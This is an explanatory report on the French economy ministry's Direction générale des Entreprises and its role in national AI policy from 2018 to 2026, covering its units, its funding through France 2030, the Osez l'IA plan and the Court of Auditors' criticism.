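# France's Direction générale des Entreprises and its place in French AI policymaking

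## What the DGE is and which of its units work on AI

The Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE) is the directorate of the French Ministry of the Economy that designs and carries out policy for businesses. It covers sectors from steel and chemicals to tourism and retail. It also covers digital policy, and has therefore come to handle much of the French state's work on artificial intelligence (AI): support for AI companies, the use of AI in small firms, and France's part in applying the European Union's AI law. However, a service under the Prime Minister manages most of the public money for AI, ministers make the political decisions, and other public bodies share in enforcing the rules.

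### How a directorate fits into a French ministry

A French ministry has a political layer and a permanent one. The President appoints the minister on the Prime Minister's proposal. The minister chooses a small group of advisers, who form a private office called the *cabinet* and leave when the minister does. The directorates sit below the cabinet, and their civil servants mostly stay through changes of government. They draft laws and decrees, run programmes, and write the notes the minister uses to make decisions. Day to day, the cabinet adviser responsible for a subject tells the directorate what the minister wants.

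When ministries disagree, the dispute goes to Matignon, the Prime Minister's office, where advisers meet with the ministers' cabinets and settle the government's position. A DGE view on an AI rule is therefore a proposal until a minister adopts it and, if another ministry objects, until Matignon settles the dispute.

The economic and financial ministries share a complex in the Bercy district of Paris and are together usually called "Bercy". In late October 2026 the Ministère de l'Économie listed six ministers there, including Roland Lescure, the Minister of the Economy; Serge Papin, who is responsible for small firms and commerce; and Anne Le Hénanff, the digital minister. The records of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, give Le Hénanff's full title as minister delegate to the Minister of the Economy for AI and digital affairs. The DGE describes itself in its *Rapport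 d'activité 2025* (2026) as working for the Minister of the Economy and the minister for small firms.

### What the decrees assign to the DGE

The DGE's legal basis is a decree of 12 January 2009 on its predecessor, the Direction générale de la compétitivité, de l'industrie et des services (DGCIS). Prime Minister Manuel Valls amended it with the Ministère de l'Économie's *Décret no 2014-1048 du 15 septembre 2014* (2014), which Emmanuel Macron co-signed as Minister of the Economy. The amendment gave the directorate its present name and widened its digital remit. The 2009 decree required the DGCIS to "propose and implement" policy in a list of fields that included information technologies. The 2014 amendment added a duty to evaluate that policy and replaced information technologies with "the digital economy" in the list.

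The wording of the DGE's responsibilities varies by field. On competitiveness and innovation in general, it only "contributes to" policy (*concourt à*), which leaves room for other ministries. On research in companies, it proposes measures in liaison with the research ministry, applies them, and helps evaluate them. The wording is stronger on the digital economy, where the DGE draws up, implements and evaluates the state's policies, as it does for industry, commerce, crafts and tourism.

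In practice the DGE decides a good deal, although deciding is not among its listed tasks. A general rule of 2005 lets the heads of central directorates sign acts within their field in the minister's name, but the authority remains with the minister, who can take back any file.

The 2014 text does not mention AI. The DGE's claim to responsibility for the subject comes from treating AI as part of the digital economy. This interpretation is straightforward for AI companies and their customers, but less obvious for research, public services or defence, where other ministries also claim responsibility.

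### Its staff and its six levers

The DGE has 674 staff in its central offices and 409 in the state's regional directorates for the economy and employment (DREETS). It sorts its means of action into six "levers": financial support, European action, regulation, protection and control, local action, and influence through labels. Its AI work falls under all six, though only loosely under two, and its power differs a lot from lever to lever.

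The DGE presents a call for AI projects as part of its own AI work, as a way to finance breakthrough innovations. The *Appel à projets des Pionniers de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) sets out the rules. The call opened in September 2025, with first-phase bids due in November 2025 and in March and June 2026. Companies apply through Bpifrance, the public investment bank. If the money runs out, the Prime Minister, rather than the DGE, can close the call early by order, on the advice of the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), the Prime Minister's service that manages the France 2030 investment programme.

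The DGE has a more direct role at the European level. European Union law allows "important projects of common European interest" (PIIEC in French), in which several member states agree on a joint roadmap and each then selects and funds its own companies' projects. The DGE steers French participation in all of them. For the AI project, which the DGE says started in December 2025, its Service de l'économie numérique issued an *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (call for expressions of interest) to companies, with the aim of building a European AI ecosystem. The DGE has also strengthened its European staff. Its 2024 organisation chart had a "mission" for European and international action, and the chart a year later has a full sub-directorate.

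The main AI regulation the DGE works on is the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems and models. The DGE claims only to "contribute" to applying it, which is probably an accurate description of its role.

The Service de l'information stratégique et de la sécurité économiques (SISSE), the DGE's economic security service, handles protection and control. It watches for foreign attempts to buy, copy or pressure companies and laboratories that the state considers strategic. In 2025 it handled more than 750 alerts and coordinated more than 110 checks on whether foreign investors had kept their promises. The clearest example of its AI work concerns a tool rather than a policy. The DGE's *Sécurité Économique Augmentée* (2021) sets out the service's project to build AI into its own software to spot threats sooner.

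In July 2025 the government launched *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI"), a plan to spread AI through the economy by awareness, training and support. From September the DGE placed "AI ambassadors" in every region, working with the DREETS and with France Num, the state's programme for digital tools in small firms. The chambers of commerce ran a parallel campaign for the DGE. Between January and November 2025 they reached 29,208 businesses, of which 7,293, or one in four, found at least one AI product that matched their needs. Over about the same period, the share of small firms using AI doubled from 13% to 26%, according to France Num's survey. The campaign probably explains little of that increase, since AI use was rising fast anyway and a firm that has heard a presentation has not necessarily adopted anything.

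The last lever is labels, which lend the state's name to a company. The DGE's established example, *Entreprise du patrimoine vivant* ("living heritage company"), is unrelated to AI and recognises some 1,300 firms with rare craft skills. The nearest AI equivalent is a catalogue of suppliers. For the DGE's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2026), the directorate and the SGPI, with help from the association Hub France IA, looked for French and European suppliers whose AI products already work and suit small and mid-sized companies. Thomas Courbe, the director general, and Bruno Bonnell, the head of the SGPI, announced the search in the DGE's *France 2030* press release and tied it to the *Osez l'IA* target of having 80% of small and mid-sized companies using AI by 2030. A place in the catalogue is not a formal label, but it may give a little-known supplier much the same benefit.

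### The digital economy service

The organisation chart in the 2025 report shows four large services that make policy under the director general. They cover industry, the digital economy, the local economy (shops, crafts and tourism), and competitiveness, innovation and business growth. None of them has a sub-directorate for AI.

The digital economy service (Service de l'économie numérique) handles most of the DGE's work on AI. It has three sub-directorates, one for networks and digital uses, one for space, electronics and software, and one for electronic communications and postal services. Their titles reflect the service's long-standing main business of telecoms, post and components, some of which has become AI policy. For example, the DGE runs an electronics strategy of about €5 billion and now justifies its semiconductor spending partly by AI's need for chips.

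The service also has three smaller units. The first handles platform regulation, where the DGE follows the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that restrains the largest online platforms, and works on the protection of minors. In November 2025 the DGE led the talks that produced a joint French and German position on bringing cloud services under the Act. This is relevant to AI because AI companies rent computing from cloud providers. In February 2025 the DGE also convened a network of the administrations and authorities that regulate digital services, but it has no say over their rulings.

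Another unit is the secretariat of the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, an advisory council on AI and digital affairs. The government announced the council after *Osez l'IA*, with Anne Bouverot and Guillaume Poupard as co-chairs. It may study any question about the development of digital technology and AI and their effects on society, the economy and the regions. The DGE describes the council as independent, but the staff who prepare its work are in a DGE service.

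That arrangement predates the council's present name. Two DGE job notices from early 2025, *Rédacteur / Rédactrice Café IA* (2025) and *Chargé(e) de mission* (2025), have a post code that combines the initials of the digital economy service with those of the secretariat of the Conseil national du numérique, as the council was then called. The first notice was for a writer on Café IA, a programme of public discussions about AI, so the secretariat was already working on AI before the council's name included it.

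The remaining unit, the commissariat for defence communications, has little to do with AI. It is a national service that the DGE's *Chargé(e) de mission Contrats publics* also places within the digital economy service.

### What sits directly under the director general

On the chart, several units sit directly under the director general, outside the four services. SISSE is one of them, but two others matter more for AI.

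The national AI coordinator keeps the national AI strategy, which the President announced in March 2018, consistent across ministries. The DGE's job notice for a deputy, *Adjoint(e) au coordonnateur national pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), lists four tasks for the coordinator, then Guillaume Avrin: overseeing €1.5 billion of AI investment under France 2030, keeping the ministries' AI projects consistent with one another, bringing companies and laboratories together, and representing France in international bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. The deputy runs the secretariat of the strategy's interministerial steering committee and follows contracts and spending with the SGPI and the agencies that pay out the money.

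The job notice this description comes from dates from April 2025 but treats a December 2023 summit as still to come. It evidently reuses an older text, and the €1.5 billion figure may be just as old. According to the notice, a review of the strategy's governance was under way, and the post might change or disappear within six months. But the coordinator was still on the chart in January 2026.

The coordinator appears on the DGE's organisation chart, and the DGE recruits his staff, but his remit covers ministries the DGE has no authority over. He can call meetings, follow budgets and point out when two ministries are paying for the same thing, but none of his four tasks gives him the power to overrule a ministry.

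PEReN, the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique, is a team of data scientists who help the state regulate digital platforms and AI. Its place on the chart is more misleading than the coordinator's. According to the DGE's job notice *Directeur (trice) de Projets* (2025), PEReN works under three ministers (for the economy, communication and digital affairs), and the DGE's director general manages only its administration and finances. Its clients include the DGE, the competition authority, the data protection authority (CNIL), and the regulators of broadcasting (Arcom) and telecoms (Arcep).

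PEReN's project teams of two to four people collect and analyse data for them, on computers that PEReN mostly runs itself. The teams might examine how a social network recommends posts, or repeat a published audit of an algorithm or evaluation of an AI model to check the result. PEReN can also start its own research. It belongs to INESIA, the AI evaluation institute that the DGE steers jointly with the Prime Minister's defence and security service.

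### The AI project team and its size

The people who do most of the DGE's own AI policy work are not shown as a unit on its organisation chart, because the DGE has organised its main tasks as projects since 2019. Each project has precise, measurable goals, and staff move between projects. The DGE counted more than 400 projects in the second half of 2025. AI is one of the larger ones, under Alexis Bacot, a "director of projects".

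Bacot's team most likely sits in the digital economy service, because that service ran the call for the European AI project and the DGE presents Bacot's work in its chapter on digital policy. The team is separate from the coordinator's office, because the notice for the coordinator's deputy lists "the DGE's teams" among the job's outside partners.

The DGE has not published how many of its staff work on AI, and any count would depend heavily on which units it included. The project team and the digital economy service would clearly count, but other units also do some AI work. DGE staff who work on commerce ran their own search for AI products and picked 33 companies to present to retailers. Spreading the use of AI is one of nine projects that the regional offices share with headquarters. Including PEReN would add a group of specialists whose work the DGE does not direct.

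### The officials in charge since 2018

Thomas Courbe has led the DGE since 27 August 2018, five months after the President announced the national AI strategy. The Council of Ministers appointed him that July on the proposal of Bruno Le Maire, then Minister of the Economy, as Le Moci's *Thomas Courbe prend la tête de la DGE* reported. He became commissioner for economic security at the same time. According to his official biography, the Ministère de l'Économie's *COURBE Thomas*, he is an armaments engineer who began on fighter aircraft programmes and then moved to the Treasury. He worked in ministers' private offices from 2010 to 2012 and was the Treasury's deputy director general before he came to the DGE. The DGE moved to project work in 2019, early in his tenure.

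Courbe's fullest recent account of digital policy is a May 2026 article (Courbe, 2026). *Maîtriser le numérique pour rester souverains* argues that digital technology is used everywhere, from factories to hospitals, courts and the armed forces, so any dependence on foreign suppliers exposes France to major risks. The DGE's response is a strategy with three pillars, and Courbe emphasises measurement. A new observatory of digital sovereignty is to publish statistics on how far France relies on products outside its control. The observatory belongs to the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, the state's planning body, so the DGE will rely on another institution's figures.

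The record of who has led the digital economy service is less complete. Mathieu Weill was its head in October 2020, when he and Courbe testified to a parliamentary inquiry into digital sovereignty (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 4*, 2020). Aurélien Palix, the head of the sub-directorate for networks and digital uses, testified to the same inquiry in April 2021 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 60*, 2021). Loïc Duflot was probably the service's head at the time of the 2025 report, which lists him on the management committee but doesn't give members' titles. Duflot has a doctorate in computer science, worked at the national cybersecurity agency, and became head of the telecoms regulator's internet and users department in 2018 (Arcep, 2018).

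Bacot is the only director the DGE's report names for the AI project itself. He credits his team with launching *Osez l'IA* and the new phase of the AI strategy under France 2030. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that he or Courbe had left. That is decent evidence that Courbe was still in his post, because replacing a director general takes a decree in the Council of Ministers, which the government publishes. It is weaker evidence for Bacot, because a project director can change jobs with much less notice, and the last firm date for him in the role is January 2026.

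## How the DGE came to lead on AI, 2018 to 2026

When the national AI strategy began in 2018, the DGE was responsible for one strand, AI in business and industry. Two years later it also housed the official who coordinated the whole strategy. The history of that post shows fairly well what the DGE gained over the period and what stayed with other bodies.

### The first phase and a coordinator outside Bercy

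The strategy, which followed a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani, aimed to strengthen research and higher education in AI, open up data, support the sectors that AI would affect most, and set an ethical framework. The Court of Auditors, which independently audits French public spending, found in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the first phase, which ran until 2022, mostly served research. The state created four university-based AI institutes and opened a supercomputer, Jean Zay, but left most of the other aims for later.

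More than twenty bodies took part, and their roles were not always clear. Inria, the national research institute for digital science, led on research. The armed forces ministry led on defence and security, and DINUM, the state's interministerial digital directorate, led on public services. The DGE was responsible for the economic and industrial strand. The state planned to put €390 million into that strand but committed only €114 million, while research got more than planned.

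The first national AI coordinator served from February 2018 to November 2019 in the Prime Minister's digital directorate, which became DINUM during that time. This was a natural place for the post because the coordinator ran a steering committee of nine ministries, the SGPI, Inria and others, and a service of the Prime Minister does not belong to any one of those ministries.

### The move to the DGE and the second phase

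In March 2020 the government moved the coordination to the DGE. The Court of Auditors attributes this to the importance of the industrial strands and of spreading AI through the economy. The government did not announce a second phase with that emphasis until 20 months later.

The coordinator's post was also smaller when it moved to the DGE than when it was created. In June 2019 the government had given Inria the coordination of research, the largest strand, and the coordinator's own team consisted of little more than a deputy. Renaud Vedel most likely held the post in these years, as the trade publication ActuIA lists him as national coordinator in its undated profile *Renaud Vedel*. The Court's account of the move does not mention who appointed the new coordinator.

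Moving the lead on AI policy to the DGE did not result in closer management. During the first phase, the administrations gradually stopped tracking progress indicators, and they did not agree on new ones until 2024.

The DGE's position became stronger with France 2030, an investment programme the President announced in October 2021. The programme includes about twenty "acceleration strategies", each setting the state's investment priorities for a sector or technology. The DGE coordinates the strategies for AI, cloud computing and 5G, while the SGPI coordinates others itself, including those for quantum technology and cybersecurity. This role is probably the clearest basis for saying that the DGE leads on AI, though France 2030 doesn't cover all of AI policy.

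The second phase of the AI strategy, announced in November 2021, was one of these acceleration strategies. It originally had three priorities: training and research; AI that is frugal, trustworthy or built into devices; and wider use of AI. Most of its measures did not start until 2023, and by then ChatGPT had made generative AI urgent. The government added it as a fourth priority and cut some existing schemes. According to the Court, spreading AI through the economy became the guiding aim of the revised phase, although nobody clearly wrote this down.

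That aim suited the DGE much better than a research programme did. Day-to-day monitoring came to focus on industrial policy for AI companies and on the place of research and training in that policy. The budget hardly reflected this focus, however. Research and higher education received about two thirds of it, and adoption by companies received 1%, or €10 million.

All of that €10 million went to IA Booster, through which Bpifrance advised smaller firms on their first AI projects. The planned budget was originally €25 million, but the government cut it in 2023 because it expected more benefit from investing in promising French AI start-ups. About 700 firms began the individual diagnosis, and about 120 of those that finished it paid for help choosing a product and planning its introduction. A further stage, in which advisers would have helped firms test the product, never started for lack of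 money. The national coordination itself thought the scheme had limited impact because individual advice is hard to scale up.

The DGE did some work on adoption outside the strategy's budget. In early 2025, for example, nearly 600 respondents to one of its calls described their experience of adopting AI. The DGE was also preparing an "AI observatory" to publish examples of problems that companies had solved with AI, hoping that competitors would copy them. The Court considered these efforts modest for the size of the task.

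### Guillaume Avrin's appointment

On 26 January 2023, higher education and research minister Sylvie Retailleau, digital minister Jean-Noël Barrot and Bruno Bonnell of the SGPI announced that Guillaume Avrin would be the next coordinator. Avrin, an engineer with a doctorate in robotics and neuroscience, had headed the AI section of the national metrology and testing laboratory, where he developed methods for evaluating intelligent machines.

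The government attached the AI strategy's coordinator to the DGE's director general and asked him to work with the SGPI and all the ministries concerned (Gouvernement français, 2023). The director general was not among those who announced the appointment. The research ministry and the SGPI evidently had a say in choosing the coordinator, and the DGE hosted him more than it directed him.

Avrin chaired two committees that met monthly. The interministerial steering committee had grown to include the national cybersecurity agency and the coordinators of the electronics, cloud and digital health strategies. A smaller strategic committee prepared the administrations' positions. To steer the strategy, Avrin relied more on consulting senior experts than on the 2024 indicators, which could quickly go out of date.

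Being inside the DGE did help in some cases. The DGE also runs the electronics strategy, and the AI and electronics teams designed a joint call for projects on AI built into devices, so that the call took account of the chips those devices need.

Political responsibility for AI was less settled. In September 2024 a secretary of state for AI and digital affairs joined the higher education and research ministry, the first time AI had appeared in a ministerial title. For about three months she and the national coordinator belonged to different ministries. That December she moved to the Economy Ministry, where the coordinator already was, as a minister delegate under the Minister of the Economy.

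### The Paris summit and the third phase

Representatives of more than 100 countries attended the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit covered AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. About sixty countries adopted its declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

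The Court's account of the summit does not mention the DGE. The directorate probably supplied briefings and contacts with companies, but there is no good evidence that it organised any part of the event. It was also not the only body to work on the strategy's next phase. A commission led by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion had already reported to the President in March 2024 on the future of AI policy.

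The government announced the third phase after a meeting of ministers on 6 February, just before the summit. This phase has four priorities: computing power and other critical parts of the AI supply chain, talent, faster adoption, and trustworthy AI. The government also promised Café IA discussions across the country in its press kit, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025).

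Ministers then adjusted the strategy at the summit, at trade and investment fairs in May and June, and at the launch of *Osez l'IA* in July. The Prime Minister's foreword to the plan (Gouvernement français, *Le plan pour diffuser l'IA dans toutes les entreprises*, 2025) presents it as the work of Clara Chappaz, then the digital minister. Besides the awareness campaign and the target for small and mid-sized companies, the plan calls for half of very small firms to use AI by 2030 and for an online academy to help train 15 million professionals. Bpifrance again provides individual diagnoses, and the state pays 40% of the cost.

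With *Osez l'IA*, the strategy finally had a large programme in the DGE's own field. The DGE also gained influence over funding for ambitious research projects. The *Pionniers de l'IA* scheme, with a planned €100 million, backs public-private projects that could transform an industry. The government's model is AlphaFold, the protein-structure software that led to a Nobel Prize in 2024. Projects must show that their idea is technically feasible, then build a demonstrator and prepare for the market, and their funding grows as they produce results. Inria and Bpifrance run the scheme, but the DGE and the SGPI steer it, according to testimony in *Où va l'IA ?* (2026), the record of a hearing at Opecst, parliament's office for assessing science and technology. In the second phase, Inria had steered the largest research scheme, and the research ministry's directorates, not the DGE, had monitored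 it.

### Avrin's departure and the vacancy

Avrin left in June 2025, according to ActuIA, which reported that Bercy was looking for a successor. He joined Arlequin AI, a Paris start-up that makes data-analysis software for governments and companies. His deputy's post was due to become vacant on 25 July 2025, according to the DGE's job notice. Since the coordination consisted of little more than these two people, it may have had almost no staff that summer.

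The only account of how long the gap between coordinators lasted comes from *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the digital minister by Antoine Valentin, a member of parliament, published on 14 July 2026. Valentin wrote that the coordinator left in July 2025 and the successor arrived in March 2026, and attributed both dates to the Court of Auditors' report. The report cannot be the source of the second date, because the Court published it in November 2025, four months before the successor supposedly arrived. The Court had also done its fieldwork between March and May 2025, when Avrin was still in office.

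The March 2026 date may still be correct, and Valentin may have confused two sources. But the date has no independent confirmation. Valentin does not name the successor, and there is no known announcement like the one for Avrin.

Valentin also claimed that nobody steered the national strategy during those eight months, and asked the minister which decisions had suffered. The claim is only partly convincing, because in the same period the *Pionniers* call opened, the DGE sent its AI ambassadors into the regions, and the European AI project began. The DGE's project team and the SGPI could evidently carry on with business policy without a coordinator. The vacancy probably did more harm to relations between ministries, since the coordinator chaired the committees where they compared plans. It is not clear whether anyone chaired them in the meantime.

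It is also uncertain whether the post still belongs to the DGE. The last firm evidence that it does is the organisation chart of January 2026, and if Valentin's dates are right, the post was vacant at the time. The governance review under way in 2025 could have moved it elsewhere.

### Where the DGE leads and where it does not

It is fair to say that the DGE leads on AI in companies. At the Opecst hearing in April 2026, Alexis Bacot of the DGE described policies to support French AI suppliers and connect them with customers. One aim was to have large companies buy €1 billion from start-ups by 2030. Bpifrance, the chambers of commerce and others deliver much of the policy, but no other ministry directorate really rivals the DGE in this field.

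Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau of Inria told the same hearing that his institute coordinates the strategy's work on research and higher education. Inria took on the higher education part in April 2024, when the national coordinator was based at the DGE. This strand had a budget of €688 million in the second phase. The Court of Auditors lists the DGE as monitoring only two of the strand's schemes, worth about €15 million together. Inria steered one, which supports open-source software libraries, and the national coordinator steered the other, which helps turn research into new companies.

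The DGE never took over defence AI either. During the first phase, the armed forces ministry managed its own AI projects, and the Court found that this strand was part of the strategy only in name. The coordinator's move to Bercy in 2020 did not change this.

In public services the DGE has a small role, mostly through its links with suppliers. When the state sought generative AI products for public bodies in April 2025, the press release, DINUM's *IA : L'État lance un appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2025), listed both DINUM and the DGE as contacts. But other bodies decide how the administration uses AI. In June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced a common AI assistant for all public employees and another to guide patients on the health insurance website, as Xinhua reported in *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026). The same month, DINUM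 published rules of good practice for state employees in its *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026). It wrote the guide with the directorates for public-sector reform and the civil service, without the DGE.

The Court's proposed general secretariat for AI under the Prime Minister would keep much the same division of labour. The DGE would remain responsible for companies but lose its national coordination role.

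## Who pays and who decides: the SGPI, the digital minister and Matignon

Most measures in the national AI strategy need money from France 2030, which the DGE cannot commit by itself. It can propose and help design a scheme, but the SGPI must sign the funding decision. For larger sums, the Prime Minister must also agree.

### From proposal to payment

A measure for companies generally starts with the DGE, and one for research with Inria. According to the Court of Auditors' November 2025 report, a strategic committee chaired by the national AI coordinator then prepares a common position. Its members include the SGPI, the ministries most involved, Inria, and the agencies that will run the calls for projects.

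The proposal then goes to the interministerial committee that governs France 2030's digital spending, which meets monthly. If the committee approves it, the SGPI signs a formal investment decision. A decision above €15 million also needs approval from France 2030's executive committee, where the heads of the directorates concerned sit, and from the Prime Minister. This stage takes several months.

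Judging by their budgets, the DGE can get its smaller schemes funded without the Prime Minister's approval, but not its larger ones. IA Booster, which advised smaller firms on AI, ended up with €10 million, whereas the €100 million *Pionniers de l'IA* scheme is far above the threshold.

Once the money is approved, an agency runs the call for proposals. The Agence nationale de la recherche, which funds research projects, sets up an international jury and sends the Prime Minister a list of proposed winners. It then signs the contracts, pays out the money and monitors the projects. Bpifrance follows similar steps, but without outside experts or juries.

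Ministers often announce a scheme long before this process is complete. In November 2021 the government announced the "IA Clusters", university centres for AI research and training that became the most expensive part of the strategy's second phase. The state first committed money to them in November 2024, two years after the universities submitted their bids.

### What the SGPI controls and what the DGE contributes

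France 2030 reserves €40.5 billion of its €54 billion for chosen sectors and technologies, and the AI strategy competes for that money with about twenty other strategies. The SGPI's signature gives it a say over every AI project France 2030 funds. It also tracks the spending and reports to parliament every quarter.

The DGE's staff know which French firms could use a grant, what chips or cloud services a project would need, and how a call might overlap with the other strategies the DGE runs. This knowledge gives the DGE a lot of influence over what the SGPI is asked to sign, particularly on industrial subjects.

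The SGPI also deals with far more AI spending than the AI strategy covers. Through the "Convergence IA" plan, it works with the national coordinator to connect the strategy to the rest of France 2030. France 2030 as a whole had committed an estimated €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024, while the second phase of the AI strategy had committed only €830 million six months later. The strategy therefore probably accounts for no more than a quarter of the programme's AI money. The DGE has some influence over the rest through the cloud and electronics strategies. But the Court of Auditors did not consider Convergence IA an overall AI policy, so the SGPI's role in this wider spending has not put it in charge of AI.

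### The ministers and Matignon

The DGE answers to the Minister of the Economy, but the digital minister usually speaks for the government on AI, so the DGE has to satisfy both. Clara Chappaz was digital minister when *Osez l'IA* began in July 2025, and Anne Le Hénanff held the post by January 2026. In his May 2026 article, Courbe presented digital sovereignty as a commitment of both Roland Lescure and Le Hénanff.

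Much of the digital minister's job is to present and defend the policy. Le Hénanff discussed her roadmap with members of parliament at a hearing in January 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff*, 2026). *Souveraineté et emplois* (Molierac, 2026) reports that she defended the government's strategy before the Senate on 4 November. She can also set priorities for the DGE's digital work, but she does not sign France 2030 investment decisions, and a scheme she announces still has to go through the SGPI.

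She works with David Amiel, the minister for public action and accounts, on the state's own technology. The two testified together to a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence in May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition commune, ouverte à la presse, de M. David Amiel* (2026). In September they signed an agreement with the French software industry to speed up the state's use of sovereign products, which numerique.gouv.fr announced in *Pacte Numérique et IA*.

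Matignon approves large investments, settles disputes and takes the lead when a policy needs many ministries at once, as with the interministerial AI committee (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle) of 6 February 2025. The committee's press kit, *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), opens with a foreword by François Bayrou, then Prime Minister, and covers research, schools, public services and data centres.

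The DGE could not have carried out the government's data centre plans alone, because they involved changes to planning, environmental and court rules, where other ministries have a say. The government had identified 35 sites, some able to take up to one gigawatt of electrical power, and wanted companies to build on them quickly. It planned to extend a fast-track planning status to large data centres and exempt them from the national public debate procedure. It also planned to remove one level of appeal in court, which it expected to save 9 to 18 months. The DGE had the more practical role of contact point for investors.

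### *Osez l'IA* from announcement to results

Most of this chain was involved in launching *Osez l'IA*: the DGE's AI team, Chappaz and the Prime Minister. Besides its targets for smaller firms, the plan called for every large French group to use AI by 2030.

The plan's funding was split up rather than held in one budget under the DGE's control. Bpifrance manages the individual diagnoses, in which an adviser looks for ways a firm could use its data and AI, and also offers state-guaranteed loans. Part of the training depends on an existing France 2030 scheme, *Compétences et métiers d'avenir*, and the *Pionniers* call also uses France 2030 money. The DGE had more direct control over the cheaper parts, such as the network of AI ambassadors, which was meant to grow to 300 people.

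The 2026 search for AI suppliers shows how much faster the DGE can move when it doesn't have to hand out grants. The DGE's *Lancement d'un Appel à Manifestation d'Intérêt* required products to be close to the state of the art and suited to small and mid-sized companies. Suppliers needed substantial roots in Europe and references from customers of that size. They applied through Hub France IA's website, with a first deadline of 5 June. The DGE published the catalogue on 30 July, less than two months later.

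The diagnoses have gone much more slowly. In September 2026, *« Osez l'IA »* (Ducellier, 2026) reported that 70 had begun, against a target of 1,000. The plan had also produced 54 "use cases" (examples of how a firm can apply AI) to cover the whole French economy. IA Booster, the scheme these diagnoses replaced, had attracted about 700 firms, though probably over a longer period.

The scheme has done poorly, but its results are weak evidence about AI use in general. The share of small firms using AI had already doubled by late 2025, when hardly any of them could have had a diagnosis. France may well reach its 2030 targets because AI products are getting better and cheaper, even if Bpifrance does not find the other 930 firms. The low take-up is stronger evidence that firms do not want this kind of help, or do not want to pay 60% of its cost.

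The Labour Ministry then entered the same field. On 22 September 2026 it presented *Impulsion IA*, a plan of 12 measures to increase the use of AI at work, particularly in small firms, according to Batiactu's *Le gouvernement lance un plan "Impulsion IA"* (2026). The plan has €80 million to help employees and companies use AI and adapt to its effects on work, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le gouvernement lance un plan pour former à l'IA*. FrenchWeb's *CPF, CFA, France Travail* (2026) reports that it aims to reach 30 million working people through existing channels such as personal training accounts, apprenticeship centres and the public employment service.

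It makes sense for the Labour Ministry to lead on training, since those channels are in its field. But *Osez l'IA* already had a training programme and was aimed at many of the same firms, so a small business owner could now reasonably wonder which plan to turn to. *Impulsion IA* also has eight times the budget that IA Booster had, so the DGE may no longer lead the larger effort to spread AI among small firms.

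### The Court of Auditors' criticism

The Court of Auditors found that the state had repeatedly spent less on AI, and more slowly, than it had announced. Its figures for the first two phases of the strategy follow.

| State funding | Phase one (2018–2022) | Phase two (2023–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First planned or announced | €1,527 million | €1,500 million |
| Final budget | No reliable figure | €1,055 million |
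| Committed | About €1,272 million | €830 million by 30 June 2025 |
| Paid | No reliable figure | €289 million by 30 June 2025 |

According to the report, the state had paid out 35% of the money committed to the second phase, but only 27% of the phase's final budget. Much of the delay was in research and higher education, where the state had paid out 26% of committed money, compared with about half in the rest of the strategy. The slow spending was therefore mostly outside the DGE's own field, although the coordinator it hosted was responsible for tracking all of it.

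In its February 2025 press kit, the government counted more than €2.5 billion as "invested" in AI since 2018, with €1.5 billion for phase one and €1 billion for phase two. Those are roughly the planned budgets, but the amount actually committed was closer to €2.1 billion.

Officials had great difficulty reconstructing the accounts for phase one because its money came from several existing funds. Phase two was easier to track because it relied entirely on France 2030, which counts in the SGPI's favour. The Court still found the governance complex, and it criticised the government for starting a third phase without thoroughly evaluating the first two.

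The money announced for the third phase looked much smaller, and some of it was not new. The cloud strategy already included €100 million for French cloud providers and €70 million for computing capacity, and €40 million for research posts had been carried over from phase two.

The Court's main recommendation on governance was to replace the national coordinator with a general secretariat for AI by the end of 2025. The secretariat would report directly to the Prime Minister, manage a budget covering all ministries, and have authority over the bodies that carry out AI policy. It would also have a team drawn from existing staff, instead of just a coordinator and a deputy. The Court argued that AI now affects most public policies and that the government can no longer treat it as one France 2030 strategy among many.

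The Court sends its drafts to the ministers concerned and publishes their replies with the final report, so the government had a chance to respond to the proposal. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had created the secretariat. The report had also recommended examples of solved AI problems and more training, and both were under way a year later. But the examples were already part of *Osez l'IA*, so only the training plan could be a response to the report.

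### Two new bodies with similar names

The government created two bodies in 2026 that deal with the administration's own technology, while the DGE deals with companies. The two bodies' names suggest a wider role in AI policy than they have.

The first is Bercy's Direction de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (DIAN), set up in June to steer the use of AI within the economic and financial ministries. Those ministries had introduced 35 AI programmes since 2015, for example to detect tax fraud and spot companies in difficulty. In 2024, the Court of Auditors had recommended managing these programmes more closely.

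In the opinion piece *Création de la « Direction de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique »*, Delpech (2026) criticises the new directorate (DIAN), arguing that Bercy never really abolishes structures but enlarges or multiplies them. There is a real risk of confusion, since Bercy now has an AI directorate that does not make AI policy for business. But there is no sign that DIAN took anything from the DGE, which published its catalogue of AI suppliers more than a month later.

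The second body is Ariane, which replaces DINUM on 1 January 2027 under decree no. 2026-1087 of 26 November 2026. It is a directorate under the Prime Minister that looks after the state's unclassified computer systems, according to the IT consultancy SFEIR's *Ariane succède à la DINUM et pourra imposer ses outils* (2026). It is not a regulator, although its full title describes it as the state's "reference authority" for AI and digital technology.

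Ariane's main new power is to make ministries use its shared tools. Its director will draw up a list of them, and a ministry will need permission to use anything else. The director can grant a temporary exemption if the shared tool does not meet the ministry's requirements for security, confidentiality or availability. The list did not yet exist when the decree came out.

The power responds to a weakness identified by three state inspectorates, IGF, IGAS and IGA (2026), which found that each administration was experimenting with AI using whatever money and skills it had, with little coordination or sharing.

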